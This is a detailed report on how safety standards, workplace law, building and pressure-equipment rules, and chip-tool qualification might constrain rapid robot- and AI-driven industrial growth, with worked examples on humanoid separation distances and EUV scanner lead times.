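When people and robots share a space without a fence, engineers protect the people in two main ways. They can make the robot slow down and stop before anyone reaches it, a method called speed and separation monitoring. Or they can let the robot touch people but limit the force and pressure of contact. The 2025 revision of ISO 10218-2 covers both. Robot Today notes that the revision also replaces the term "collaborative robot" with "collaborative application", because an arm that is safe handing over a sponge may be dangerous handing over a knife.

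For the first method, engineers calculate how much closer the person and the robot can get before the robot stands still. In simplified form, the minimum separation is

*S* = *v*<sub>h</sub>(*t*<sub>r</sub> + *t*<sub>s</sub>) + *v*<sub>r</sub>*t*<sub>r</sub> + *b* + *m*

*v*<sub>h</sub> is the person's walking speed, which safety engineers usually take as 1.6 metres a second, and *v*<sub>r</sub> is the robot's speed. The robot takes time *t*<sub>r</sub> to detect the person and *t*<sub>s</sub> to brake, and travels a distance *b* while braking. The margin *m* allows for sensor error and an outstretched hand. The table's illustrative values are a reaction time of 0.1 seconds, a margin of 0.2 metres, and braking times of 0.3 seconds for the fast arm, 0.075 seconds for the slow arm and one second for the walking humanoid.

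| Robot | Person walks | Robot moves before braking | Robot brakes | Margin | Separation needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm at 2 m/s | 0.64 m | 0.20 m | 0.30 m | 0.20 m | 1.34 m |
| Arm at 0.5 m/s | 0.28 m | 0.05 m | 0.02 m | 0.20 m | 0.55 m |
| Humanoid walking at 1 m/s | 1.76 m | 0.10 m | 0.50 m | 0.20 m | 2.56 m |

An arm that slows down as a person approaches can therefore keep working with that person quite close. Mantis Robotics (2026) sells one that senses nearby objects, adjusts its speed and needs no fence. Slowing down helps a humanoid much less. If it might topple as it comes to a stop, engineers must add at least its height to the separation distance, which raises it from 2.56 to about 4.2 metres. Even a humanoid that is standing still could fall on anyone within about 1.6 metres.

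Limiting contact force does not solve this either. ISO/TS 15066, the 2016 specification whose guidance the revised standard absorbed, set force limits for each part of the body, including chest limits of 140 newtons for a sustained squeeze and 280 newtons for a brief knock. A 66 kg robot weighs about 650 newtons, so a quarter of its weight resting on someone's chest would exceed the squeeze limit.

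### What the missing standard changes in law

The European Union has no harmonised standard for the hazard of a walking robot falling, so makers cannot yet get the presumption of conformity for it. They can normally still self-declare conformity, because walking robots as such are not among the listed products that need a notified body. But they must show in their own risk assessment that they have dealt with the hazard, without an agreed test for it.

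European standards bodies began adopting ISO 25785-1 in January 2026, according to DIN's *Safety requirements for industrial mobile robots with actively controlled stability*. The Serbian standards institute's entry for the project, *prSRPS EN ISO 25785-1:2026* (ISS, 2026), links the European version to the Machinery Regulation but does not mark it as harmonised. Even if the standard is published in 2028, it would not be harmonised until the Official Journal cites it.

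Learned balance software could prevent the makers of some humanoids from declaring conformity themselves. If staying upright protects people nearby, an authority might treat balance control as a safety function. The software would then need a notified body's assessment if it kept learning after the sale, and possibly even if it didn't.

In the United States the missing standard does not block sales, because no agency approves industrial robots. Robot Today describes a voluntary American technical report, R15.108, that gives makers and employers a documented method for analysing the hazards of legged and balancing robots until the ISO standard is ready.

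### China plans mandatory standards

China is making many humanoids before finishing the rules for them. On 28 February 2026 it released a national system of humanoid standards in six parts (Xinhua, 2026, *China releases national standard system for humanoid robotics and embodied AI*). Most of the system appears to be a plan for standards that committees have yet to write, so Robot Today seems to overstate it by calling it a complete framework that certifies a robot's intelligence on a five-level scale. A draft guide reported in August calls for at least 100 key standards by 2028 (周, 2026, *国家人形机器人产业标准体系建设指南将公开征求意见*). The industry ministry has also proposed technical requirements for particular jobs, such as inspecting electrical substations, where wheeled robots cannot reach about 30% of the inspection points (Tang, 2026, *Standards Proposed for Humanoid Robots*).

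In December 2026, the ministry took a stricter step and proposed nine mandatory national standards. ITHome's *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* reports that they include electrical safety, mechanical safety and ethical design. The ethics standard would require robots to keep identifying themselves as robots and would forbid them to encourage emotional dependence. These rules matter for companion robots but hardly at all for factory robots. Each standard is to be written within 18 months, according to 72news.ru's *Китай решил запретить роботам вызывать у людей эмоциональную зависимость* (2026). If work starts early in 2027, the texts would be ready around the middle of 2028, close to the target date for ISO 25785-1.

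Makers must meet a mandatory standard, but the standard alone does not require an outside body to approve each design. China requires certificates from designated bodies for product types listed in a separate catalogue. Humanoids do not need certification there now, but they would if the government added them to that catalogue or otherwise made approval a condition of sale.

### Whether the gap holds back deployment

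Prather and Keller argue that without clear, harmonised standards, deployment will stay slow, inconsistent and confined to tightly controlled places. Mantis Robotics goes further and claims that safety, rather than intelligence, is the bottleneck to scaling AI robots. Both have an interest in these conclusions, because Aaron Prather, who led the study group, works for the standards organisation ASTM International, and Mantis sells safety technology. Neither counts the orders that buyers cancelled or postponed because there was no standard.

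Their argument is plausible for workplaces that people share with robots. A buyer's safety department needs some basis for approving a robot, and a published standard supplies one. Franklin similarly says that standards are not law, but that companies have to comply if customers or regulators demand certification. Such demands would make certification a de facto requirement, which is hard for a walking robot to meet while the standard is missing. Mantis had the testing company SGS Fimko certify its arm to ISO 10218-1 and a general standard for safety controls, but no laboratory can certify a biped to ISO 25785-1 because that standard has no final text.

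The lack of a dedicated standard does not seem to have held back humanoid production. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a report by the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates that humanoid output doubled roughly every six months between 2022 and 2025. Industrial arms have had their own ISO standard since 2006, but their yearly output now takes about eight years to double. The comparison is a little unfair, since humanoids started from almost nothing. Denain and Rivière also caution that most buyers want humanoids for research or marketing, because most of today's models cannot do much useful work. That may explain the lack of large factory orders better than the lack of standards does. Prather and Keller also concede that the return on buying a humanoid is still unclear.

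Until safety standards arrive, companies can fence off the robot's work area so that nobody is nearby if it falls. They can also run small pilots with trained staff. In the United States, they can pay a private laboratory for a field evaluation, an on-site inspection of the robot's electrical equipment. This can satisfy a local inspector, but it does not determine whether the robot will fall on someone. Pilots and field evaluations work best for a few robots at a time, while a company can put a fence around a whole building.

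A lawsuit against Figure AI, an American humanoid maker, suggests what can happen when a company is the main judge of its own product. Robert Gruendel, its former head of product safety, filed the suit in a federal court in California on 21 November 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025). Gruendel alleges, according to Thubron's *AI robots with the power to crush skulls?*, that he warned executives that the robots could fracture a human skull and that one had cut a quarter-inch gash in a steel refrigerator door while malfunctioning. He also alleges that the company "gutted" a safety plan he had presented to investors and dismissed him after he complained. Figure says it dismissed him for poor performance and that his claims are false.

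He is seeking damages and a jury trial, and the press has reported no ruling or settlement. Even if he is right, the case concerns one company and doesn't show how common such disputes are. A published standard might not have saved his job, but it would have given him and the investors fixed requirements to check the plan against.

### Standards or gearboxes

Denain and Rivière estimate that the world made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025. Suppliers already make enough cameras, batteries and bearings for far more. The tightest limit is the supply of precision reducers, the gearboxes that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into the slow, strong movement of a joint. Denain and Rivière's reference robot needs six planetary reducers and four cycloidal ones. Suppliers make about 3 million planetary and 2 million cycloidal reducers a year, enough of each for 500,000 humanoids. The actual limit is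 lower, because other industries need reducers too, and robots with very dexterous hands might need three times as many.

Output has risen fast since then. China made more than 40,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026, and an official expected over 100,000 for the full year, according to Global Times' *China’s MIIT proposes mandatory ethics standard* (2026). The official figures may count robots differently from Epoch's estimate, but if the two are roughly comparable and output keeps doubling every six to nine months, it will pass 500,000 a year in 2028, about when ISO hopes to publish its standard. Denain and Rivière expect reducer output to have at least doubled by then. Making reducers requires micrometre tolerances but no clean rooms, and Chinese suppliers are already expanding.

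With unlimited money, a new robot plant could open in China in six to nine months, though ten to twelve is more usual there, and most Western countries need two years or more. Converting an existing car plant takes six to ten months. Denain and Rivière think that if demand surged at the end of 2027, making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year would be clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million would be plausible. Making more than 15 million would require things to go unusually well. They assume that people run the expansion, and they mostly leave out robots that build robots, which would speed it up after the first few waves.

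The present ceiling of 500,000 humanoids a year is small compared with the labour a growth loop would need. If each humanoid did the work of four full-time employees, as Binder assumes for his robots, a year's output at that ceiling would replace two million workers, while American manufacturing alone employs more than 12 million. An output of 5 to 10 million a year would replace 20 to 40 million workers, but in Denain and Rivière's scenario production doesn't reach that rate until the end of 2030.

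Supply will probably limit the number of humanoids before standards do, since a maker can lawfully sell every robot it builds. The missing standard limits where those robots can work. This matters most in the early years of a loop, when robots would have to work alongside people in existing factories, and least in new plants that keep people out.

Governments can restrict the supply of humanoids without certifying any design. From 29 December 2026, Chinese exporters need a licence to ship certain legged robots, and Global Times reports that the controls also cover specified robotic joints, software and technologies. A Western factory that depends on Chinese joints could therefore have to wait for Chinese export approval even if its robot needs no product certification.

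## Factories without workers: what safety law still requires

A robot that might fall over is much less of a safety concern in a building where nobody works. Few such buildings exist so far, and most plants that journalists call "dark factories" still employ people. Xiaomi's smartphone plant in Beijing is one of the better documented examples, and Xiaomi often used the label at first, according to All About Industries. *Inside Xiaomi's Beijing factory* (Zhakiyanova, 2026) reports that about 220 people oversee a single 310-metre production line there. They inspect phones, deal with faults and check quality. People also still clean camera lenses by hand under a microscope, according to Schmidt's *Factory visit at Xiaomi*.

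Schmidt compares this with a conventional line, which needed about 450 employees to make 300 phones an hour. The new line makes 600. If these figures, which seem to be Xiaomi's own, are right, labour per phone has fallen by about three-quarters. New Atlas reports that Xiaomi's founder counts eleven production lines, so the plant as a whole probably employs far more than 220 people. At the company's car plant, robots assemble the body frames without human help, but KrASIA reports that 1,000 people work each of its two shifts.

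### Who still works in an automated plant

FANUC, a Japanese robot maker, comes closer to the growth loop because its robots help make robots. FANUC's *Full Automation Using ROBOTS* describes a factory, opened in 2000, in which robots cut, bend, weld and paint the metal cabinets for robot controllers. *Direct input and output system*, a paper on FANUC's material handling, describes production that can run unattended for 720 hours, or 30 days. FANUC itself claims less, saying that the renewed cabinet factory should run for long hours with "minimal staff", and its *Factories* mentions only long periods of unmanned machining. Neither account gives a headcount.

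A Philips shaver factory in the Netherlands runs 128 robot arms with nine people, according to La Gaceta's *A oscuras y sin empleados*. The nine workers audit quality, repair and calibrate the arms, and reprogram the lines for new models. The figure may be unreliable, since the same article claims that nobody works inside Xiaomi's production area.

Reporters from Xinhua, China's state news agency, visited a machine-tool maker in Shenyang in September 2026 and found more than ten large machining centres running at night with almost nobody in sight. Each worker used to tend one or two machines and load them by hand. The workshop also has software that detects open flames and smoking, which suggests people still go in. At an ore-processing plant on the same tour, the staff run everything from a control room two kilometres away.

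The remaining jobs are mostly inspection, repair, changeovers and remote supervision. Only repair and some changeovers require a person to go near a machine that could kill them.

### American workplace law needs an employee

American workplace safety law places few requirements on a plant with nobody in it. The *OSH Act of 1970* applies to "employment performed in a workplace" and defines an employer as a person in business "who has employees". Employers must follow OSHA's standards and, under the general duty clause, provide their own employees with a workplace free of recognised serious hazards. The Act creates no duty to protect neighbours, products or machines.

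A company with no employees is therefore not an employer under the Act. More realistically, a company might employ people in an office and run a plant elsewhere with no workers in it. The company would be an employer, but the plant would not expose any of its employees to danger.

Most of the safety requirements for an ordinary robot cell come from two standards. The guarding rule, in eCFR's *General requirements for all machines*, protects "the operator and other employees in the machine area". The lockout rule, in OSHA's *The control of hazardous energy (lockout/tagout)*, covers servicing during which a machine could start unexpectedly and injure an employee.

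| Rule | While nobody is in the plant | When a technician enters |
|---|---|---|
| Machine guarding | No employee to protect | Guards, fences or light curtains must keep the technician away from moving parts |
| Lockout | Does not apply, even if robots are repairing a machine | The technician must shut the machine down, isolate it and lock it off |
| General duty clause | No employee to protect | The employer must deal with serious hazards that no standard covers, such as a robot that might fall |

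Lockout has the largest practical effect. The technician shuts the machine down, cuts it off from every source of energy and locks each switch or valve so that nobody else can turn the machine back on. They then release any stored energy, such as compressed air or the weight of a raised arm, and check that the machine is de-energized. The employer must write the procedure down, train staff in it and have it inspected at least once a year. New machines must also have switches that accept a lock, so a company that expects even occasional human repairs should buy lockable equipment at the start.

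The lockout rule does not cover normal production unless an employee has to bypass a guard or reach into the danger zone. Some employers' lawyers have used the word "unexpected" in the rule to narrow it further, arguing that a machine cannot start unexpectedly if the injured worker knew it was running. OSHA (1999) answered a letter about this argument by saying that the guarding rule generally covers production and the lockout rule covers servicing. Automated plants jam, and the lockout rule counts clearing a jam as servicing, so it applies to that work.

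This lockout rule does not cover power plants under a utility's exclusive control or construction sites, but OSHA has separate rules for them. The duties still apply when a contractor does the repairs, because the repair firm is the technician's employer. If the plant's owner is also an employer, the two companies must tell each other their lockout procedures.

### European law also covers the machine

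The European Union has similar duties for employers, which also apply only where there are workers. But its Machinery Regulation applies to the machine itself, so a robot cell that a company builds for its own plant needs the usual self-declaration even if nobody will ever work beside it.

Keeping people out during production makes the risk assessment easier, because a fence and a door switch that stops the robots may be enough. But the assessment must also cover installation, cleaning, clearing jams and repair, and the design must let people do those jobs safely.

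Automation can also enlarge what the company has to assess. Machines that work under common control as an integral whole count as one assembly, which needs its own declaration in addition to those for its parts. The European Commission's guidance on the older Machinery Directive says an assembly need not extend to a whole industrial plant, so a company can usually divide a large factory into sections. In most cases, the company still makes the declarations itself.

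### Deaths shift towards repair work

*Robot‐related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) has the best American count of robot-related deaths at work. Larry Layne, a researcher at the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), searched descriptions of fatal work accidents for words such as "robot" and "driverless", then read each case to confirm that a robot was involved. He found 41 deaths in 26 years. In 32 of them, a robot moving under its own power made contact with the victim.

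Maintenance appears in 24 of the 41 descriptions. Of the 17 that specify the kind of maintenance, 12 involve clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault. One worker climbed on top of a robot to look for tools, and the moulding machine started its next cycle. Another was removing debris from a driverless forklift when it restarted.

| Period | Deaths | Maintenance mentioned | Maintenance not mentioned |
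|---|---|---|---|
| 1992–2004 | 19 | 8 | 11 |
| 2005–2017 | 22 | 16 | 6 |

Better records may partly explain the shift towards maintenance. The space for describing each accident grew greatly from 2011, and the share of descriptions that name the type of robot rose from about half to nine-tenths. Some early deaths could have happened during maintenance that nobody recorded.

Of the 41 deaths, 17 had descriptions that did not mention maintenance, and these deaths might not have happened if operators had been absent but people had still done all the repairs. In the later period, this applies to only 6 of the 22 deaths. Both counts are more likely too high than too low, because some descriptions probably leave maintenance out. The data therefore support the view that removing operators concentrates the danger in repair work. They do not show whether an hour of repair has become more dangerous,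 because Layne had no figures for hours worked near robots.

Deaths are few and stayed roughly level while annual robot installations worldwide rose from about 50,000 to 400,000. NIOSH had earlier expected deaths to rise and had counted 61 for 1992–2015, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *NIOSH Creates Robotics Research Center* (2017), more than Layne counted over a longer period. Layne's stricter check of each case may explain the difference, since the count depends heavily on what qualifies as a robot death. Robots also cause severe injuries, which are less visible than deaths. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, a newer analysis of severe injuries reported to OSHA, recommends sensors that detect individual limbs and measures to reduce finger amputations.

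In 1979, a robot arm killed a worker at an American car plant, and about 30 minutes passed before anyone found him. A technician injured while working alone in an unstaffed factory could lie there for much longer unless someone monitors the work remotely.

Robots could eventually take over repairs as well. FANUC already uses devices that clean its dies automatically. In a fully automated growth loop, the danger to staff would nearly disappear, and most requirements of American workplace law would no longer apply. Until then, a loop that builds more robots also creates more jams for people to clear.

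### Permission to build and occupy the factory

Most building and fire code requirements still apply to a factory without workers, because the codes protect firefighters, neighbours and later occupants as well as staff. In the United States, a local building department usually checks the plans against its version of the International Building Code, a model code written by a private association. It issues a permit, inspects the work and certifies the building for occupancy. Fire officials review matters such as sprinklers, alarms and the storage of dangerous materials.

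Some requirements apply as though a factory had workers even when it has none. The model code bases exit capacity on floor area, at one person for every 100 square feet of industrial space, so a 100,000-square-foot factory needs exits for 1,000 people. The local code official may accept a lower figure based on the number of people who will actually be there, but does not have to.

A new building material can need approval too. The American model building code lets a local official accept an unfamiliar product if it performs as well as the code requires. To avoid having to show this separately in every town, a manufacturer normally pays a private body, such as the ICC Evaluation Service, to assess the product and publish a report. Officials often rely on these reports but don't have to.

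The European Union requires outside checks even for some ordinary materials. A notified body must certify the production controls at a plant that makes structural steel, and for cement it also tests samples. A new steel mill therefore needs this certificate before it can sell standard beams for construction. If no harmonised standard covers a product, its maker can seek a voluntary European assessment, but a member state may require its own approval, as Germany does for many new structural products and building methods.

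Construction is the largest sector in Binder's fastest-growing economy. Legally, nearly all of it depends on site permission, because no regulator approves a whole factory design for use everywhere. Product approval mainly affects the materials, which other sectors make, and builders can avoid most new-product approvals by using familiar steel and concrete.

Prefabrication could change this balance. Many American states have programmes that approve factory-built modules, often using private inspectors to check them during production. The local official then deals mainly with the foundations, connections and site. Module approval adds a form of product certification, but it could suit a growth loop well because one approved design can serve many factories.

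### What Binder saves by removing the workers

Binder estimates the gain from no longer building things that exist only for workers. He removes all offices, shops and services such as payroll. He also takes 10% off factory buildings, which include toilets, locker rooms and car parks, and off vehicles, which have drivers' cabs. He calls the 10% a rough estimate. If plants run round the clock and construction times are short, these cuts raise the maximum growth rate from about 0.68 to 0.88 a year, before any allowance for consumption. The doubling time falls from about twelve months to nine and a half.

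Most of the saving comes from offices, so relaxing safety rules on the factory floor would add little to it. The 10% saving on factory buildings depends partly on local officials letting owners leave out exits and toilets. Binder is more confident about removing these human needs than about his other ways of speeding up production with existing technology. But his figures assume that AI eliminates all regulatory time, so they leave out the wait for permission to build.

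### Boilers and pressure vessels need an outside inspector

A tank of compressed gas can destroy a building and injure people beyond its walls, even if the factory has no workers, so most industrial countries require an outside check of pressure equipment. This includes power-station boilers, chemical reactors, refrigeration systems and the vessels in which alumina refineries dissolve bauxite. Many ordinary factories also have pressure equipment, because their grippers and machine tools run on compressed air.

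The EU's Pressure Equipment Directive covers equipment designed for more than 0.5 bar above atmospheric pressure. For a gas tank, the maker multiplies the maximum pressure in bar by the volume in litres. The result, together with the danger of the gas, determines the category. For gases that are neither toxic nor flammable, the main thresholds are:

| Pressure times volume | Category | Outside check |
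|---|---|---|
| Up to 50 | None | None; the maker follows sound engineering practice |
| 50–200 | I | None; the maker declares conformity |
| 200–1,000 | II | A notified body monitors final checks or approves the maker's quality system |
| 1,000–3,000 | III | A notified body examines the design and oversees production, or approves a full quality system |
| Over 3,000 | IV | A notified body always examines the design, and also checks the units or the quality system |

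A 500-litre argon tank at 10 bar scores 5,000 (pressure times volume), which puts it in Category IV. Ten 50-litre tanks at the same pressure would hold the same amount of gas, but each would score 500 and fall into Category II. Tanks for flammable gases such as hydrogen reach Category IV at 1,000. Simple welded air tanks come under a separate directive, which also requires a notified body above a score of 50.

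For equipment in Category II and above, a third party must also approve the procedures for welding pressure-bearing joints and the welding personnel. For a welding robot, the personnel are normally the people who set it up and operate it. The rules do not seem to anticipate a plant that replaces those people with AI, which would have an approved procedure but no personnel for the third party to approve.

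The Directive does not cover blast furnaces, most turbine casings, or vessels for casting and melting metal. Nuclear equipment whose failure could release radioactivity comes under nuclear rules instead.

The United States relies more on inspecting each vessel. Most states require boilers, and many require other pressure vessels, to meet the code of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME). A manufacturer first obtains an ASME certificate by showing reviewers its quality system and its work. For each vessel, it then calculates the wall thickness, collects certificates for the steel and qualifies its welding procedures. An authorised inspector, who usually works for an insurer or inspection company, checks the records and watches a pressure test. The manufacturer usually fills the vessel with water and raises the pressure to at least 1.3 times the working limit. If the vessel passes,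 the manufacturer stamps it and the inspector signs its data report. Manufacturers can skip the individual inspection for some small vessels.

After a boiler or pressure vessel is installed, the state or its appointed inspectors may have to approve it before use and then examine it at regular intervals. The requirements and intervals differ by state.

Pressure equipment therefore still needs certification, except in the smallest sizes. Reusing an existing design avoids new engineering, but the American system still requires an inspection for almost every large vessel, so doubling the number of vessels roughly doubles the number of inspections. European makers can avoid much of that growth by having a notified body approve a whole plant's quality system.

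Many of the approvers are private companies and can expand, but new inspectors need experience and must pass examinations, so adding them takes time. EU law also allows a member state to authorise a large industrial group's own inspection department to assess equipment for use only in the group's plants, provided that the department is independent of production. These departments cannot carry out every assessment procedure, but a group running a growth loop could use one to supply some of its own inspectors.

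## Chip factories: voluntary equipment standards and long tool qualification

No regulator in the United States or the European Union has to approve a new design of chip-making machine before a chip factory, or fab, installs it, even though these machines contain toxic and flammable gases, high voltages, lasers and fast-moving robots. The fab's owner decides what to accept, mostly by following guidelines from SEMI, the industry association for chip equipment. The owner then spends months checking that the machine makes good chips, far longer than anything an outside body requires takes.

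### Guidelines that buyers make compulsory

SEMI's main safety guideline, S2, covers a tool's effects on health, safety and the environment. Its topics include emergency stops, electrical design, fire protection, chemical exhaust, radiation, noise, earthquake bracing and interlocks (switches that cut off power or gas when someone opens a panel). A companion guideline, S8, covers ergonomics, such as how far a technician must reach or how much they lift. SEMI keeps revising S2. The July 2024 edition changed the sections on high-pressure systems, flammable substances and dismantling old equipment, according to Nguyen (2024), in *New Version of SEMI S2-0724 Published*.

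No statute requires a tool to meet S2 or S8, but buyers write them into purchase contracts and usually ask for a report from an outside evaluator. S2 therefore works as de facto certification. Intertek's *Understanding SEMI S2* (2026) describes fabs using S2 to confirm that a tool is safe enough before it enters the building. Intertek, which sells these evaluations, calls the report the key to a buyer's acceptance.

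An evaluator might spend a few days testing the machine, and the whole evaluation, including documents and repairs, might take roughly a month or two. The toolmaker can usually do this alongside its own testing and does not need to repeat it for every copy. Evaluators are private companies and can expand with demand.

S2 sets levels of performance, so a maker may use new technology the guideline did not foresee if it works at least as well. Because the requirement is contractual, a buyer can drop it. A company that built chip-making tools for its own fabs could do without the outside report, and S8 would have little purpose in a fab without technicians.

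### Where the law comes in

SEMATECH, a research consortium of chipmakers, described S2 in an early guidebook as partly a guide to the codes and regulations that equipment must meet anyway. In the European Union, a chip-making tool is machinery, so its maker normally declares that the tool meets the machinery rules and applies the CE mark itself. The maker also self-declares that the tool does not cause harmful electrical interference.

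In the United States, the main legal check on chipmaking tools is for electrical safety. Toolmakers sell many models in small numbers, so a full listing by a nationally recognized testing laboratory (NRTL) can be not worth the cost. Where a state or city requires approval, a private laboratory's field evaluation of the installed tool can be enough. Each tool needs its own evaluation, but the inspection normally takes days.

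Fire codes restrict the building more than the tool. Fabs use arsine, which is lethal at very low concentrations, and silane, which can ignite on contact with air. American model codes limit how much of such materials a fab may keep in its production area, based partly on floor space. They also require exhausted gas cabinets, leak detectors and automatic shut-off valves. A local fire official checks all this before production starts. A new process chemical may need an agency's review before anyone can supply it.

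Governments also control where the most advanced tools may go. The Netherlands requires export licences for the best lithography machines, which print circuit patterns, and has kept the most advanced type out of China. These licences depend on the buyer rather than the design's safety, but they could still leave a country without the tools its growth loop needs.

### From the toolmaker's factory to good chips

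A new fab needs hundreds of tools. In *Tooling up the CHIPS Act*, an article for the consultancy Deloitte, Hamling says that equipment accounts for about half of the $10–12 billion cost of a leading-edge fab and that most tools take several weeks to install. Scanners, which project circuit patterns onto the silicon wafers that are cut into chips, are the hardest to install. The most advanced scanners use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes them.

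The first stage is factory acceptance. ASML normally assembles the whole scanner at its own site and tests it against specifications agreed with the customer, according to SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry newsletter. It then takes the machine apart and ships it, largely by air. At the fab, engineers rebuild it and connect it to power, cooling water, gases, vacuum and exhaust, a job called hook-up.

The next step is site acceptance. *Intel completes acceptance testing of ASML’s EXE:5200B high-NA EUV scanner* (van Gerven, 2025) describes it as a formal check that the delivered tool meets the contract's requirements for performance, accuracy and throughput under fab-like conditions. The chipmaker then compares the tool's results with those of tools already in production, a step called matching. In process qualification, the chipmaker runs wafers through the complete manufacturing sequence and measures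 the yield, the share of chips that work. Production then increases during the yield ramp, while engineers find and remove the causes of defects. Some chip buyers also run their own reliability tests on the finished chips.

Waiting for test wafers can delay tool qualification. *Minimizing The Risk Qualification Test Wafers Have On The Manufacturing Readiness* (Howe, 2001) examines an Intel fab in Massachusetts that was preparing to make a new generation of microprocessors. Many tools could be tested only with wafers that had already gone through part of the process. The new fab could not yet make these wafers, so it asked Intel's existing fabs for them.

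Howe found that the existing fabs had little reason to help, because Intel judged their managers on saleable wafer output. When a request needed time on a heavily used tool, each fab waited for another to volunteer, and reaching agreement could take several weeks of meetings. The installation schedule also kept changing, partly because electricians were unavailable or the clean room was unfinished. In a fast-growing loop, each wave of new fabs would similarly take some capacity from the fabs before it.

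High-NA scanners are a new type of EUV machine with larger optics that print finer detail. Tom's Hardware's *Intel shares biggest unboxing video ever* reported that Intel's first one arrived in Oregon in 250 crates and would take 250 engineers about six months to install. Installation took just under five months, according to Braun in *High-NA-EUV facility set up in 5 months*. ASML and Intel had skipped the factory test and did the first full test at the fab.

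Intel (2024) announced in April 2024 that assembly of its first High NA EUV scanner was complete and calibration had begun. A later model meant for production passed acceptance testing by December 2025. In July 2026, ASML's *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* (2026) reported that Intel was shipping processors made partly with the new scanners, at yields matching those of the older ones. It took 27 months to get from the first assembled machine to saleable chips. Intel had qualified the relevant layers on both kinds of scanner, so its production did not depend on the new one.

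An established model can start work sooner. The Japanese chipmaker Rapidus received its first EUV scanner in December 2024. Tom's Hardware's *Rapidus is first Japanese company to install ASML's cutting-edge EUV machine* reported that Rapidus expected to finish installing it that month and start a pilot line in April 2025. But a pilot line makes trial wafers, and Rapidus did not plan mass production until 2027.

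### "Copy Exactly!" and the price of a change

Intel once let each plant choose its own equipment. In *Copy Exactly Establishing Competitive Manufacturing Capabilities* (2024), Craig Barrett, who ran Intel's manufacturing and later the whole company, recalls six plants that nominally used the same technology but had different tools and recipes. He says moving a product between them was "next to impossible". Yields also fell whenever Intel moved a process from its development fab to a new plant, and took a long time to recover.

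Intel responded with a policy it called "Copy Exactly!". A new fab copies everything that might affect the process, including tool models, software settings and the lengths and bends of pipes. A modern chip needs hundreds of steps that affect one another in ways engineers do not fully understand, and Intel had once traced a serious fault to the length of a cooling hose. If a copied fab has worse yields than the original, engineers can look for a mistake in the copying, rather than sort through a hundred intended differences that could each be the cause.

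The policy slows changes because every fab using the process must adopt them together. Fong (1998) followed one proposal through the system in *Evaluation of Continuous Batch Processing for Vertical Diffusion Furnaces*. An engineer had to write a white paper, and up to three internal boards reviewed it: specialists from every fab, a group concerned with yield and reliability, and a change-control board. The boards handled more than 75 white papers a week. A change to the process itself could also need a trial on production wafers, which typically lasted about 30 days.

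Fong proposed only a change to a work rule. He wanted technicians to use a rack built into Intel's furnaces, where the next batch of wafers could wait. Intel had used the rack in two earlier generations of its process, but nobody could find data showing that it kept wafers clean, so engineers ran an experiment on dust. They then ran a second experiment to check whether heat from the furnace might grow oxide on the waiting wafers. Neither experiment found a significant problem. Intel then updated its control software and trained four shifts of technicians.

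AI could speed up some of this. Fong thought a searchable archive might have turned up an old dust test and saved a week. But whoever designs the trials on real wafers, a wafer can take two or three months to pass through a leading-edge fab.

This evidence is from the 1990s, though Intel still says it transfers each new process identically from a central development fab. Other chipmakers may be less strict. In a growth loop, a company with this policy could build the same fab many times with little new engineering, but it would have to qualify every better tool. Replacing a fab's technicians with robots would probably count as a change too, since even loading a furnace in a different order did.

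### One scanner from order to production

Suppose a chipmaker orders a standard EUV scanner in October 2026 for a fab that already uses that model. In July, ASML (2026) said it was close to having all the EUV orders it needed for 2027, so the scanner is unlikely to arrive before early 2028. The other durations below are illustrative and guided by the cases above.

| Stage | Who controls it | Months |
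|---|---|---|
| Waiting for a slot, manufacture and factory test | Toolmaker | 15 |
| Dismantling and shipping | Toolmaker | 1 |
| Installation and hook-up | Toolmaker and chipmaker | 4 |
| Electrical and fire inspection | Laboratory and local officials | 0.5 |
| Site acceptance | Chipmaker | 1.5 |
| Matching and process qualification | Chipmaker | 4 |
| Total | | 26 |

Outside approval takes about 2% of the time, the chipmaker's own tests 21%, installation 15%, and waiting, manufacture and delivery 62%. These figures leave out the S2 evaluation because the tool model already has one. If the design were new and a two-month evaluation delayed everything else, outside approval's share would rise to about 9%, but a new design would also lengthen the chipmaker's tests. Removing every outside approval would therefore hardly speed up the supply of chips.

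### The dispute over chips as the slow link

Binder does not see how chip production could hold back an economy already organised for rapid growth. Replying to readers of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, he argues that fabs are a small part of the capital such an economy needs, and that if they take a long time to build, companies can order early and build more of them.

Under the cost of delay he uses elsewhere, a two-year wait in an economy growing at 0.59 a year multiplies the effective cost of a fab by *e*<sup>1.18</sup>, or about 3.3. If fabs made up 2% of all capital, this would raise the total capital requirement by only about 4.5%, because their share is so small.

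Some of Binder's readers doubt that money can buy the extra capacity. One thinks it depends on whether much higher spending can quickly expand a very complex industry with long lead times, and suggests that chips might become the bottleneck at the fourth doubling even if they are not at the first. Another suspects that EUV lithography would be hard to expand, but that production of less advanced chips would not. Binder concedes that he has not studied the question in detail and that one of the larger sectors in his data could hide a bottleneck.

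Recent figures from ASML support the doubters, at least for the next few years. ASML expects to ship about 65 standard EUV scanners in 2026, plans 30% more capacity in 2027 and is studying another 30% for 2028. It has similar plans for immersion scanners, an older type that prints less fine detail. Morningstar's *ASML Earnings* converts the plans into machines:

| Scanners per year | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
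|---|---|---|---|
| Standard EUV, planned or under study | 65 | 85 | 110 |
| Standard EUV, if output doubled every 1.2 years | 65 | 116 | 206 |
| Immersion, planned or under study | 130 | 170 | 220 |
| Immersion, if output doubled every 1.2 years | 130 | 232 | 413 |

CNA's *Chip tool giant ASML nudges up outlook as AI-driven demand outruns supply* (2026) reports that ASML cannot fully meet demand in 2027 or 2028 and that some customers want to place orders for 2030. ASML has started a large expansion in Eindhoven, but the first phase will not be ready until 2029. Until then, it can raise output partly by upgrading machines already in fabs, often through software alone.

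These figures show that ASML cannot quickly make more scanners today, even when demand is very strong, so a loop might spend its first years waiting for them. But the figures describe a company that depends on human workers and specialist suppliers. They do not show how fast ASML could grow if AI and robots did the work, which is the situation Binder models.

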